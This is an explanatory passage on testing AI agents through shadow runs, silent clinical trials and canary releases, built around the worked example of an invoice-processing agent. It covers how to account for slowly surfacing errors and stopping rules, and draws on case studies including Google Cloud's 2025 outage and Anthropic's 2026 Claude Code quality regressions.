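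Weighting the sample of agreements up to the full set, Wang estimated that the new model was right in 88.8% of the 880 cases and wrong in about 99. Only 29 of those errors were among the disagreements. In the other 70 or so, both models made the same decision and the scheduler thought it was wrong, so reviewing only the disagreements would have missed about seven in ten of the new model's errors.

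The review also showed that, by the scheduler's judgement, the new model wrongly approved 27% of the caregivers who should have been left out, compared with 20% for the old one. It made up for this by wrongly rejecting far fewer. Measured against the recorded decisions, the rates of wrong approval were nearly the same, at 23% for the new model and 22% for the old one when rerun. All these figures depend on one scheduler, and Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than the models do, even when all of them would suit the shift.

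A company can copy the design by having the accountant check every large disagreement, plus a random sample of the invoices on which agent and clerk agreed, without knowing who chose what. An engineer's blog post, nlathia's *Shadow mode deployments*, describes a simpler version. The team ran text classifiers for automatic support answers in shadow mode, and the system sent staff a sample of the classifiers' decisions to check. Within days the team knew the classifiers' precision (the share of the cases they picked that were right) and recall (the share of the right cases that they picked).

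An expert can find only errors that are visible in the evidence available at the time. The accountant, too, may accept a delivery date on which the warehouse will turn out to be full, and that mistake can be found only once the outcome is known.

The outcome also depends on what the clerk did, so, as in a replay of old records, it can't show how a delivery date that the clerk refused would have turned out. The outcome is better for judging the agent on questions of fact. If an audit finds a duplicate payment, the agent was right to flag that invoice, because it was a duplicate regardless of what anyone did with it.

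When an outcome takes very long to appear, a company can measure an earlier result that is correlated with it. *AI as an intervention*, an article on medical AI, recommends this for shadow tests in hospitals. For the invoice agent, the company could use the entries that accountants move at the monthly close as a proxy for the errors that the annual audit will find. After the audit, the company should check whether the two are correlated.

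### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have published more about shadow mode than companies with office agents have. They call it a silent trial: a model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. Most of these models only produce a score, so the trials avoid the problems of withholding an agent's writes. But hospitals often check the predictions against outcomes that take months to appear, so the trials are useful for thinking about delayed errors.

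*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The condition resolves without treatment in some children, but others have an obstruction and need surgery. The model estimated the probability of an obstruction from ultrasound images. It was trained on 1,643 kidneys in 294 patients, and the team first tested it on a fifth of that collection.

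They measured its accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 in the first test but 0.50 in the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys scanned between August and December 2020. At the chosen cut-off, it classed every kidney in the trial as obstructed.

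The team found that the new patients were younger than the old ones and that a larger share of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs, while those in the silent trial were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to between 0.84 and 0.85. They then retrained the model on both collections and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, in which it scored 0.91 to 0.92. It still classed nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys as obstructed, because the team had set the cut-off to miss as few obstructions as possible.

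The first test could not have revealed the problem, because its images came from the same collection as the training images. An invoice agent could fail in the same way if its test invoices were tidy text files and the real ones arrived as photographs of crumpled paper.

Kwong and colleagues judged the predictions by whether the child eventually had surgery. This is a much better measure than the clinician's opinion on the day, but it still depends on people's decisions to operate. If surgeons operated on a child who would have recovered anyway, that kidney would count as obstructed. A child who needed surgery only after the team had collected its data would count as unobstructed. The clinicians did not see the predictions, so the model at least could not influence the outcomes used to judge it.

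A later worldwide review of silent trials, summarised in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found huge differences in how hospitals ran them and what they measured. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. There are no formal guidelines yet, but the CANAIRI project, presented in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), is working on them. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also concludes that silent evaluation is not standardised, though it can be a useful step between tests on old data and unrestricted use.

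Shadow mode also raises an ethical problem when nobody acts on a warning. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting a life-threatening reaction to infection, notes that running such a model silently complicates informed consent, since the model may produce a warning that no clinician sees. The invoice agent raises a milder version of this problem. If it flags a duplicate at 10:00 and the bank will pay it at noon, the company loses money if it does nothing, but stopping the payment changes the outcome it meant to observe. The company can decide in advance which warnings someone will act on, and mark those cases in the log.

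### Published shadow runs of agents

Running agents in shadow mode is common advice. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* puts shadow runs at the top of a four-layer testing scheme and expects more advanced customers to use them for every significant release. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for a first agent. According to the guide, a shadow run can uncover missing data, needless escalations and corrections that employees had been making without telling anyone.

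Published results are scarce. The closest match to the invoice agent is Adaptive's system, which extracts details from construction bills and assigns each one to a cost code, the category of work it belongs to. Experts judge the cases where the shadow agents and the live records differ. For every proposed software change, Adaptive also replays a fixed set of about 4,000 bills, which takes around eight hours.

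Radzewicz reports that Adaptive more than tripled its accuracy on cost codes in the first month without losing precision, and then released the agents to 100 early customers. He gives no starting or final accuracy, so tripling could mean going from 10% to 30% or from 30% to 90%. Adaptive's stated goal is at least 95% for each field. He also doesn't report how many disagreements the experts examined, how often the live records were wrong, or whether any errors surfaced weeks later. The post is on Adaptive's marketing site, where the company had little reason to dwell on failures.

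*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives fuller figures, but for a program that checks an agent's output rather than for an agent. On its first run in shadow mode, the checker raised a false alarm because it mistook a star-rating field shared by about ten sources for suspicious repetition. In live use, the alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the problem that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without raising any alarm. This is good evidence that false alarms had become uncommon, although a checker that raised them on one day in ten would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in 26 days. The results do not show whether the checker would catch a real fault, because it caught none in that period.

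Borovkov and colleagues' support agent has the most detailed live results, but it went live without running in shadow mode first. The company logged its operators' work, typically for a week, and trained a model on the logs. It used the model as a copilot, then let it act alone when a second model was confident enough in the proposed step. In a controlled comparison with about 15,000 customers in each group, the agent completed 45% of sessions by itself and cut operators' working time per customer by 39%. Operators who rated the results without knowing which group they came from found no significant difference in correctness, but ratings of finished sessions would not reveal a mistake that the customer discovers a month later.

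None of these accounts describes tracking an agent's shadow decisions long enough for delayed errors to appear. The case for tracking them that long is based mostly on the hospital trials and the reasoning above.

### What a shadow run costs

The company pays for the agent's computing while still paying the clerk, and pays again if it runs the old version twice to measure noise. Wang's old model cost between $1.90 and $7.70 per 1,000 decisions. If each of the invoice agent's 20 calls per invoice cost as much as one of those decisions, one run on a day's 1,000 invoices would cost between $38 and $154. A more capable model would cost several times as much.

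Reviewers may well cost more. If checking an invoice takes three minutes, a daily sample of 100 takes an accountant five hours. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the agents in their survey relied mainly on people for evaluation, so this expense is hard to avoid. Once the estimates stabilize, the accountant can check fewer of the invoices where the agent's output matches the live result, but will then take longer to find rare errors.

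Shadow runs also add load to shared systems. Microsoft lists zero impact on production as an advantage of shadow testing, and this can be true if the new version runs on separate machines with its own data. GitHub, which ran its old and new code together, warned that Scientist slowed the live system and advised introducing each experiment gradually. If a shadow agent looks up live orders in a system that limits queries per minute, it can use up the limit and leave the clerks waiting. Reading from a nightly copy or running the agent on only one invoice in ten avoids this.

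The log is a second store of private data, including suppliers' emails, bank details and whatever else the agent read. Unless the company runs the model itself, an outside provider also receives this data. Hospitals need permission even when nobody acts on the predictions. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a silent study in the United States typically qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board must also determine whether the system counts as a medical device. Removing names and account numbers from the log protects people, but it may remove the detail needed to explain a duplicate payment later. The company could keep the originals under stricter access and give reviewers a masked copy.

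GitHub recommended running an experiment only for as long as it takes to gain confidence. When an agent's errors are slow to appear, the comparison can continue after the agent stops running. The company might run the invoice agent in shadow mode for a month, switch it off, and later compare its log with the findings of the annual audit.

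## Setting the size, length and stopping rules of a canary release

In a canary release, unlike in a shadow run, some suppliers receive the agent's payments or replies. The company therefore has to decide beforehand how many invoices to give the agent, how long to wait for its mistakes to appear, and which results should end the trial.

### Preparing the canary

The company first freezes the agent's model, instructions, tools and memory of earlier jobs. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a procedure for agents that write changes to their own instructions or memory. Each change has to pass an offline test and then a canary before it becomes permanent. The agent may not change itself during the canary, because the changed version would not have passed the offline test. The invoice agent could also change during the canary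 if it keeps notes about suppliers, since its notes could make it behave differently on day 10 than on day 1. The company can stop it from adding notes until the canary ends. The company should also ask the model's provider for a fixed version, because an update during the canary would mix the results of two different agents.

A website's canary usually limits only the share of traffic. For agents, Lonkar suggests also limiting which customers the agent serves, which tools and data it can use, how many tool calls it may make, how long it may run and how much it can spend. The invoice agent might handle 50 of the 1,000 daily invoices, all from suppliers the company has paid before, with no payment over £500 and no permission to change bank details. These limits reduce the possible damage but narrow the evidence, since the canary would not test how the agent handles a £40,000 bill. Lonkar adds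 that shadow mode or approval of each action may suit an agent that changes records better than acting live. Lonkar tested the procedure only in a statistical simulation, not on a real agent.

The company should assign whole suppliers to the canary, not individual invoices. Google points out that the canary's response to a client's first request may change the client's second request, which may then go to the control group. For example, if the agent asks a supplier to resend a bill in another format, a clerk may receive the resent bill and book it as a new invoice.

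Assigning by supplier makes the effective sample smaller than the number of invoices. Lonkar warns that treating several tasks from one user's session as independent understates the uncertainty. If the agent always misreads certain invoice layouts and never misreads others, 1,000 clean invoices from 20 suppliers amount to 20 observations, and the agent might still misread the layouts of up to about 14% of suppliers. Many small suppliers therefore make a better canary than a few large ones. The company should choose them at random, because staff would probably pick the easy ones.

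The other 950 invoices can serve as a control group, but Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, recommends a control the same size as the canary. The control should run the old version, start at the same time and receive the same kind of work. For the invoice agent, it could be a second random set of suppliers who together send about 50 invoices a day. Clerks would book these as usual, and an accountant would check both sets without knowing who booked each invoice. If the accountant checked only the agent's invoices, the agent would look worse than the clerks merely because someone was looking for its mistakes. Google also advises against comparing results before and after a change, because so much else varies with time. The clerks' February invoices would therefore be a poor baseline for the agent's March invoices.

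### Choosing a few measures

Google automates much of this comparison. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It compares measures such as the crash rate in the canary and the control to judge whether the canary is "meaningfully worse". The result is either pass or fail, and one failed check fails the whole evaluation. Its designers left out a confidence score because every release tool would then need its own rule for acting on the score.

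Teams at Google usually got much better results from a few good measures than from everything their services recorded. Each extra measure can raise a false alarm, and after enough false alarms people stop paying attention. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which teams ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. Google advises ranking the measures by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and keeping no more than about a dozen.

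The service mostly makes relative comparisons, which work badly for a measure that is normally zero. If clerks made no duplicate payments last month and the agent makes one, the relative increase is infinite, even though there was only one duplicate. The company can set separate fixed limits for rare and serious errors, and should avoid hiding them in an average. In Spinnaker, a group of measures can pass even if one of them fails, so the guide recommends marking a vital measure as critical, which makes the whole canary fail if that measure does.

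### When the canary and the control share records

The agent and the clerks use the same ledger, supplier list and bank connection, so each can affect the other's results. If the agent saves a wrong discount in a record that several suppliers share, clerks will apply it too. Both groups' error rates then rise, and the comparison shows little difference even though the agent caused the mistakes. If a clerk corrects one of the agent's errors without reporting it, the agent also looks more accurate than it is.

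A fault can even make the canary look better than the control. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe outages at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, in which a new version changed the format of some data. The old version couldn't read the new format, so the canary had fewer errors than the rest of the system. CloudKitchens now also follows whole orders from one service to the next, which shows whether customers are getting their food, whichever version handled each step. An office could likewise follow each bill from the supplier's email to the bank statement.

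Google recommends using fixed limits alongside the comparison, because the canary and control groups can get worse together. The company using the agent might pause it if there are more than three duplicate payments across the whole office in a month, whoever made them. Recording who last changed each shared record helps trace a spreading mistake to its source.

Delayed errors can also be wrongly attributed to the canary. Google describes a 30-minute canary that fails because its metric counts errors over the past hour, including some from before the canary began. Similarly, an invoice canary that counts mistakes by the day someone finds them will include mistakes clerks made months ago. The company should instead date each mistake by the action that caused it.

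### What a clean run proves

Suppose the agent handles n invoices and makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is p and the invoices are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After 100 clean invoices, the error rate could still be 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300. Surgeons use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to doctors who read reports of operations without complications, and gave it as valid for more than 30 patients.

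The rule reproduces a well-known figure for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is at least that safe, it must drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, got the same result from the exact formula. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

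Such figures ignore everything known about the car beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that any developer would take many precautions first, and that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence. For the invoice agent, 300 correct entries in a shadow run and another 300 in the canary could support an upper bound of 0.5% on the error rate, as long as the version, the mix of suppliers and the quality of checking were the same in both. The shadow entries provide no evidence about problems that arise only when a reply is sent, such as a confused supplier.

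The calculation for cars also relies on people noticing every death immediately. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking three things before drawing conclusions from a report that a treatment had no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. These checks matter for AI agents too, because an error in an invoice may not be noticed until the monthly close.

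### Adding the detection delay

Let r be the number of canary tasks a day, p the error rate and τ the mean detection delay. Suppose each hidden error has the same chance of coming to light every day, however long it has been hidden, so that the delays follow an exponential distribution. By day T, an error made on day s has come to light with probability 1 − e^(−(T − s)/τ). Adding this up over the whole canary gives the expected number of visible errors:

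r·p·[T − τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))].

The table applies the formula to the invoice agent, with an error rate of 1% and a mean delay of 30 days. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the days are working days. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of visible errors.

| Canary | Errors made | Expected number visible | Chance of seeing at least one |
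|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (r = 50) for 1 day | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5% for 2 days | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10% (r = 100) for 2 days | 2 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 5% for 21 days | 10.5 | 3 | 95% |
| 5% for 30 days | 15 | 5.5 | 99.6% |

After two days at 5%, the company will almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. If it then gives the agent all 1,000 daily invoices, the agent will make about 280 errors over the next 28 days, compared with 14 if it had stayed at 50 a day. By day 30, the company will have discovered only about 100 of the 280.

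The formula also corrects the 3/n rule. If the company waits for errors to surface by themselves, n should be r·[T − τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))] instead of the number of invoices handled. After two days n is about 3, so 100 invoices without a visible error provide about as much evidence as three invoices that were checked perfectly and had no errors. After 21 days n is about 295, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%.

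At first, the number of visible errors grows roughly with the square of the time, because the agent keeps making errors while older ones get more chances to surface. Lengthening the canary therefore helps more than enlarging it by the same factor. Doubling its share from 5% to 10% shortens the wait for three visible errors from 21 days to between 14 and 15.

For the same reason, a canary prevents fewer errors than its size suggests. At full volume, the company could expect three visible errors after a little over four days, when the agent would have made about 43 in total. A canary with 5% of the invoices would make about 11 errors before three were visible, which is about a quarter as many.

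Real delays are less regular than an exponential distribution implies. Some mistakes are discovered only at the monthly close, so the canary must run past the close to catch them. Google advises that a canary of a slow process, such as video encoding, should last at least as long as one unit of work. For an invoice, that unit arguably ends at the close rather than when the agent replies.

Some errors never surface. If a quarter of all errors stay hidden, the wait for three visible errors grows from 21 days to 25. The company can use past corrections to estimate the mean delay, but including recent months will make the estimate too short, because the errors that take longest to surface are still hidden.

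### Five to ten percent for a day or two

Typical advice for applications built on language models, given in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), is to expose 5–10% of traffic to a change at first and watch response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. In the invoice example, such a canary has a 1% to 6% chance of showing at least one of the delayed errors.

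The advice works much better for faults that appear at once. Two days at 5% cover 100 invoices, which gives a 95% chance of seeing any such fault that affects at least 3% of invoices. Ordinary software often needs less time. Davidovič and Beyer's service works with as little as five minutes of data, and Spinnaker's suggested starting point is three hours, with at least 50 readings of each measure. At 5%, the invoice agent would handle about 19 invoices in three hours of an eight-hour day.

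Short canaries catch many faults of this kind. Dauginis and Chen report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases at CloudKitchens in the third quarter of 2025. In its early months, the canary system most often caught failing or slow responses, crashes and programs that ran out of memory. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

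A short canary can also work if volume is high enough. A service with a million tasks a day and the same error rate and delay would make about 1,000 errors in a two-day canary with 5% of tasks, and could expect about 33 of them to be discovered in that time. This helps only if reports of mistakes reach whoever is judging the canary. A business that handles a few hundred or a few thousand tasks a day doesn't have enough volume to make up for a short wait.

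### Checking instead of waiting

The company can find errors sooner by checking for them. Suppose an accountant checks all 50 of the agent's invoices every day and catches 80% of the mistakes. The accountant can be expected to find 50 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.4 mistakes a day, so finding three takes 7.5 days, compared with 21 days of waiting. At three minutes per invoice, the checks take two and a half hours a day. Checking the control group with the same care doubles that time.

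Next-morning checks also leave time to correct a wrong entry before the close or cancel a wrong payment before the bank makes it.

The company also needs to test the 80% catch rate, which it could do by putting 20 invoices with known mistakes in the accountant's pile. If the accountant finds 16, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, so it would take between about 6.5 and 10 days to reach three expected finds. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones.

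Checking can't catch delivery promises that only later turn out to be impossible to keep. If these make up half of the agent's mistakes, eight days of clean reviews provide no evidence about that half. The agent makes only one such promise every four days, so the company would have to wait about 32 days to expect three to surface.

A language model could do the checking more cheaply, but it may be too lenient. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed versions each, some better than the current version and some worse. When an automatic evaluator overrated every version by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule that used its scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 of the series. A second rule, which used an estimate of the evaluator's bias from a separate sample, accepted none. But when that sample was unrepresentative and made the bias look like 0.05, the second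 rule failed in every series. The smallest sample in these simulations was 5,000 tasks for each version and measure, which would take the invoice canary 100 days.

### Early signs of slow errors

Some measures can point to a slow error before anyone has found a case. Suppose clerks book 4% of invoices to the repairs account and the agent books 8%. After ten days, with 500 invoices in each group, the clerks have made 20 such entries and the agent 40. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, and an accountant can check the agent's 40 entries right away. Counting entries by account takes no extra review, so the company can include all of the clerks' invoices in the comparison.

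Other candidates are how many times the agent retries a payment, how often it passes a case to a person, and how many suppliers write back with a question. Each detects only certain errors. A duplicate payment, for example, may barely change the share of each account.

Google suggests starting with a small canary to check for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, then running a larger one for metrics that need more data.

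### When the clerks make mistakes too

The 3/n rule suits errors that should almost never happen. But clerks also book invoices wrongly, so a few mistakes by the agent don't show that it is worse. Suppose the accountant finds three mistakes in 300 of the agent's invoices and one in 300 of the clerks'. Dauginis and Chen use Fisher's exact test for small samples like this. If the agent and the clerks were equally accurate, the test gives a 31% chance of a gap at least this large in the clerks' favour.

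Telling the two apart takes far more invoices. If the clerks' error rate is 1% and the agent's is 2%, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

At 50 invoices a day, this takes 37 days, even if the accountant catches every mistake. If the agent's error rate is 1.2%, each group needs about 34,000 invoices, which would take more than two and a half years.

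The same thing happens with cars, where Kalra and Paddock's figure rises from 275 million miles to 8.8 billion if the aim is to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. If a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing that it is safer takes about 11 billion miles.

Most companies can decide in advance how much worse than the clerks the agent may be, then test whether it stays within that margin, without measuring the exact difference. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the agent and the clerks both have a true error rate of 1%, about 1,225 invoices in each group give an 80% chance of showing that the agent is less than one percentage point worse. Collecting that many invoices takes about 25 days.

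### Rules for stopping

The company should write down its stopping rules before the canary starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. One case is enough to stop the canary for the worst errors, such as the agent sending money to a bank account that doesn't belong to the supplier.

For lesser errors, the company can use a stopping rule from clinical trials. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial of a vein treatment for multiple sclerosis, sets 4% as the highest acceptable rate of serious adverse events. The investigators start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then update the probabilities as results come in. Once the probability that the true rate exceeds 4% reaches 90%, they consider whether to continue. A table calculated in advance shows when this happens, for example at two events among 27 patients or three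 among 44.

With a limit of 1%, the same calculation would trigger a review after two errors in the first 109 invoices, three in the first 174 or four in the first 243. Only invoices that somebody has checked should count. Including invoices whose errors have not had time to surface would make the agent look safer and delay the review.

Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a company runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate at 20 evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. Lonkar therefore recommends either fixed limits or statistical methods designed for repeated checks. The simplest such method divides the 5% by the number of planned checks, so each of 20 checks uses a threshold of 0.25%. This is stricter than necessary and makes real faults harder to detect.

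The two kinds of wrong decision also do different amounts of harm. Stopping a good agent wastes some clerks' time, while expanding a bad one may produce hundreds of wrong entries. CloudKitchens rolls back soon after a check fails, but waits longer before it extends a release. At first, it rolled back after any failed check, and unreliable measures led to many unnecessary rollbacks. The company now sorts its checks into three levels. If a critical check fails, the release is rolled back immediately. If a warning check fails, an engineer is called to decide whether to roll back. The results of a debug check are only recorded until the check has proved reliable.

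A company can test its own rules by splitting the clerks' invoices into two groups and treating one as the canary. Davidovich and Chamley recommend comparing a version with itself in this way, and the comparison should always pass.

Trying again after a failure weakens any rule, because a bad version may pass by luck on a later attempt. Google's canary service also learns what is normal from past releases, and Davidovič and Beyer warn that if a team keeps retrying a dangerous change, the service eventually stops flagging it. For offline tests of successive versions, Lonkar divides a fixed risk of accepting a bad version among all the attempts. With a total risk of 5%, the first version gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, so each new attempt needs stronger evidence.

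Lonkar also says someone should have explicit authority to stop the canary. In an office, any clerk or accountant who sees a serious mistake could have this authority, and one named manager could decide whether to restart. Requiring staff to ask permission first may delay the stop.

Stopping the agent doesn't correct the errors it has already made. In the example with a 30-day delay, three visible errors on day 21 mean that seven or eight more are probably still hidden. The company should hold the agent's scheduled payments and check all of its roughly 1,050 canary invoices, not just the three with visible errors. To do this, the company will also need a record of which version handled each invoice, when, and what corrections the company has already made.

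### Widening in steps

The evidence from each stage can set the size of the next. If the accountant checks 50 invoices a day, would catch 80% of the visible mistakes in them, and finds none in 7.5 days, the rate of visible mistakes is probably below 1%. At 200 invoices a day, the agent should then make no more than about two a day. If the accountant keeps checking 50 invoices a day and finds no mistakes for another 22.5 days, the rate is probably below 0.25%, and the agent could take all 1,000 daily invoices with no more than two or three visible mistakes a day.

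When errors are slow to surface, the rollout needs a soak period, which is a wait between stages. During the soak, the company can keep the agent running at the same volume or pause it. In the earlier example, pausing the agent after ten days limits it to five errors instead of about 11, but the expected number of surfaced errors doesn't reach three until about day 33, rather than day 21. Pausing is better suited to errors that are expensive to correct.

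Each stage should also include work that the earlier ones left out, such as larger payments and new suppliers, because the bound applies only to the kinds of invoice the agent has already handled. At the last stage, the company might leave 50 invoices a day with the clerks for a few more months, so that it still has a current control group when the slowest errors appear.

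## Errors that pass a staged rollout unnoticed

A company can roll out a change in stages, see every check pass, and still ship a fault to every user. Several large technology companies have published detailed accounts of this happening to them. Most concern ordinary software, whose faults became obvious once they took effect, so it is fairly clear what each rollout missed. One concerns an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, whose users complained for weeks before the company could explain what was wrong.

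### Code that did not run during the rollout

Google Cloud's Service Control program checks each request against the customer's permissions and quotas, and each region runs its own copy. Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a version with an additional quota check, which engineers released region by region from 29 May 2025. Every region stayed healthy during the rollout because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one in that time.

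On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields to the database that Service Control reads. The database copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed everywhere, restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the faulty code everywhere, using an emergency switch that its developers had included. Some large regions took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs overloaded the same database. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the knock-on effects lasted about seven hours, and the companies affected included OpenAI and Shopify.

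Longer waits between regions would not have helped, because the code had been live for two weeks without failing. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout.

In its report, Google blames the lack of a feature flag, a setting that turns on a new feature for a few projects at a time, starting with Google's own. Google argues that engineers would have caught the fault in staging if they had used a flag. Hochstein asks how Google can know this when the fault stayed hidden for two weeks in production. The doubt seems justified, because turning the feature on for an internal project would not trigger the fault unless that project had a policy with blank fields. A test with such a policy would have exposed it. Google also promised to spread policy data gradually, which would have limited the crash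 to the first places the data reached. Hochstein wonders whether this will cause new faults when regions temporarily hold different data.

The invoice agent could have a similar fault. Suppose one document in 2,000 is a credit note, which reduces an earlier bill, and the agent books every credit note as a new bill. A canary that handles 50 documents a day for 21 days has a 59% chance of containing no credit notes. If a tax rate changes on 1 April, a canary in March can't test the new rate.

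The company can create such cases in its staging environment. It can also record which kinds of document the canary covered and treat the first documents of any other kind as a small release of their own. An accountant would then check the first few credit notes before their entries take effect, even if the notes arrive months after the canary ended.

### A rare state and a small drop in quality

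In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published in April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result | Why Anthropic released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which seemed worth the faster replies |
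| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | The tests missed a bug that needed an hour of idleness |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | The tests were too narrow to show the loss |

The first change was a misjudgement rather than a hidden fault. Anthropic knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results, told users about the new default and let them change it. Most users kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change after users said they would rather wait for better answers.

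The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits are available at each step. The new code should have removed old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and the agent kept working with almost no record of its reasons.

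The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were using a different build from the public one. An experiment that ran only inside Anthropic made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how reasoning was displayed hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing public builds. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

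Idle sessions are common for some users, although Anthropic described them as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A canary among ordinary users would have included many idle sessions, provided it ran for well over an hour.

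Even then, an overall average could have hidden the bug. Suppose 5% of sessions resume after an hour's idleness, and the bug raises their failure rate from 10% to 20%. The failure rate across all sessions rises only from 10% to 10.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, Anthropic would need about 45,500 sessions with the change and as many without it. If it compared only resumed sessions, it would need about 155 in each group, which would take about 3,100 sessions of all kinds per group to collect. Someone has to decide to count resumed sessions separately, but that is an obvious choice for a change that affects only them.

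The third change was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing the instructions one line at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

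A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. If a model solves 70% of tasks without the instruction and 67% with it, detecting the difference by the same standard takes about 3,000 tasks per version. With 500 tasks each, the expected difference is about as large as its standard error. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because neither can get an easier set by luck.

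The changes also obscured one another, because each affected different users at different times and the first two overlapped for 13 days. At first, Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It had faced a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs overlapped. One of those bugs affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but users' reports didn't point to any one cause. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can miss a decline that users notice along the way.

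A control group would have helped with all of this. If each change had first gone to its own random 5% of users, Anthropic could have compared them with everyone else instead of trying to interpret the total number of complaints. Anthropic has since promised soak periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent. It will also have more of its staff use the exact public build. It didn't say how long the soak periods would last. A day would probably be enough for the idle-session bug to affect many users, but the 3% drop could go unnoticed for months unless somebody measured enough tasks.

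Some measures change sooner than success rates do. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit of 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files, in which Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching before it acted towards editing first. A company can calculate the ratio of reads to edits as soon as a session ends, so it could compare canary and control on the first day. The same article quotes a user who warned that quality drops are obvious in interactive use but may stay hidden in automated pipelines until three tasks later.

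### Changes that bypass the rollout

CrowdStrike makes security software for Windows computers. It releases new versions of the program itself and, separately, frequent content updates that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, a content update crashed computers around the world.

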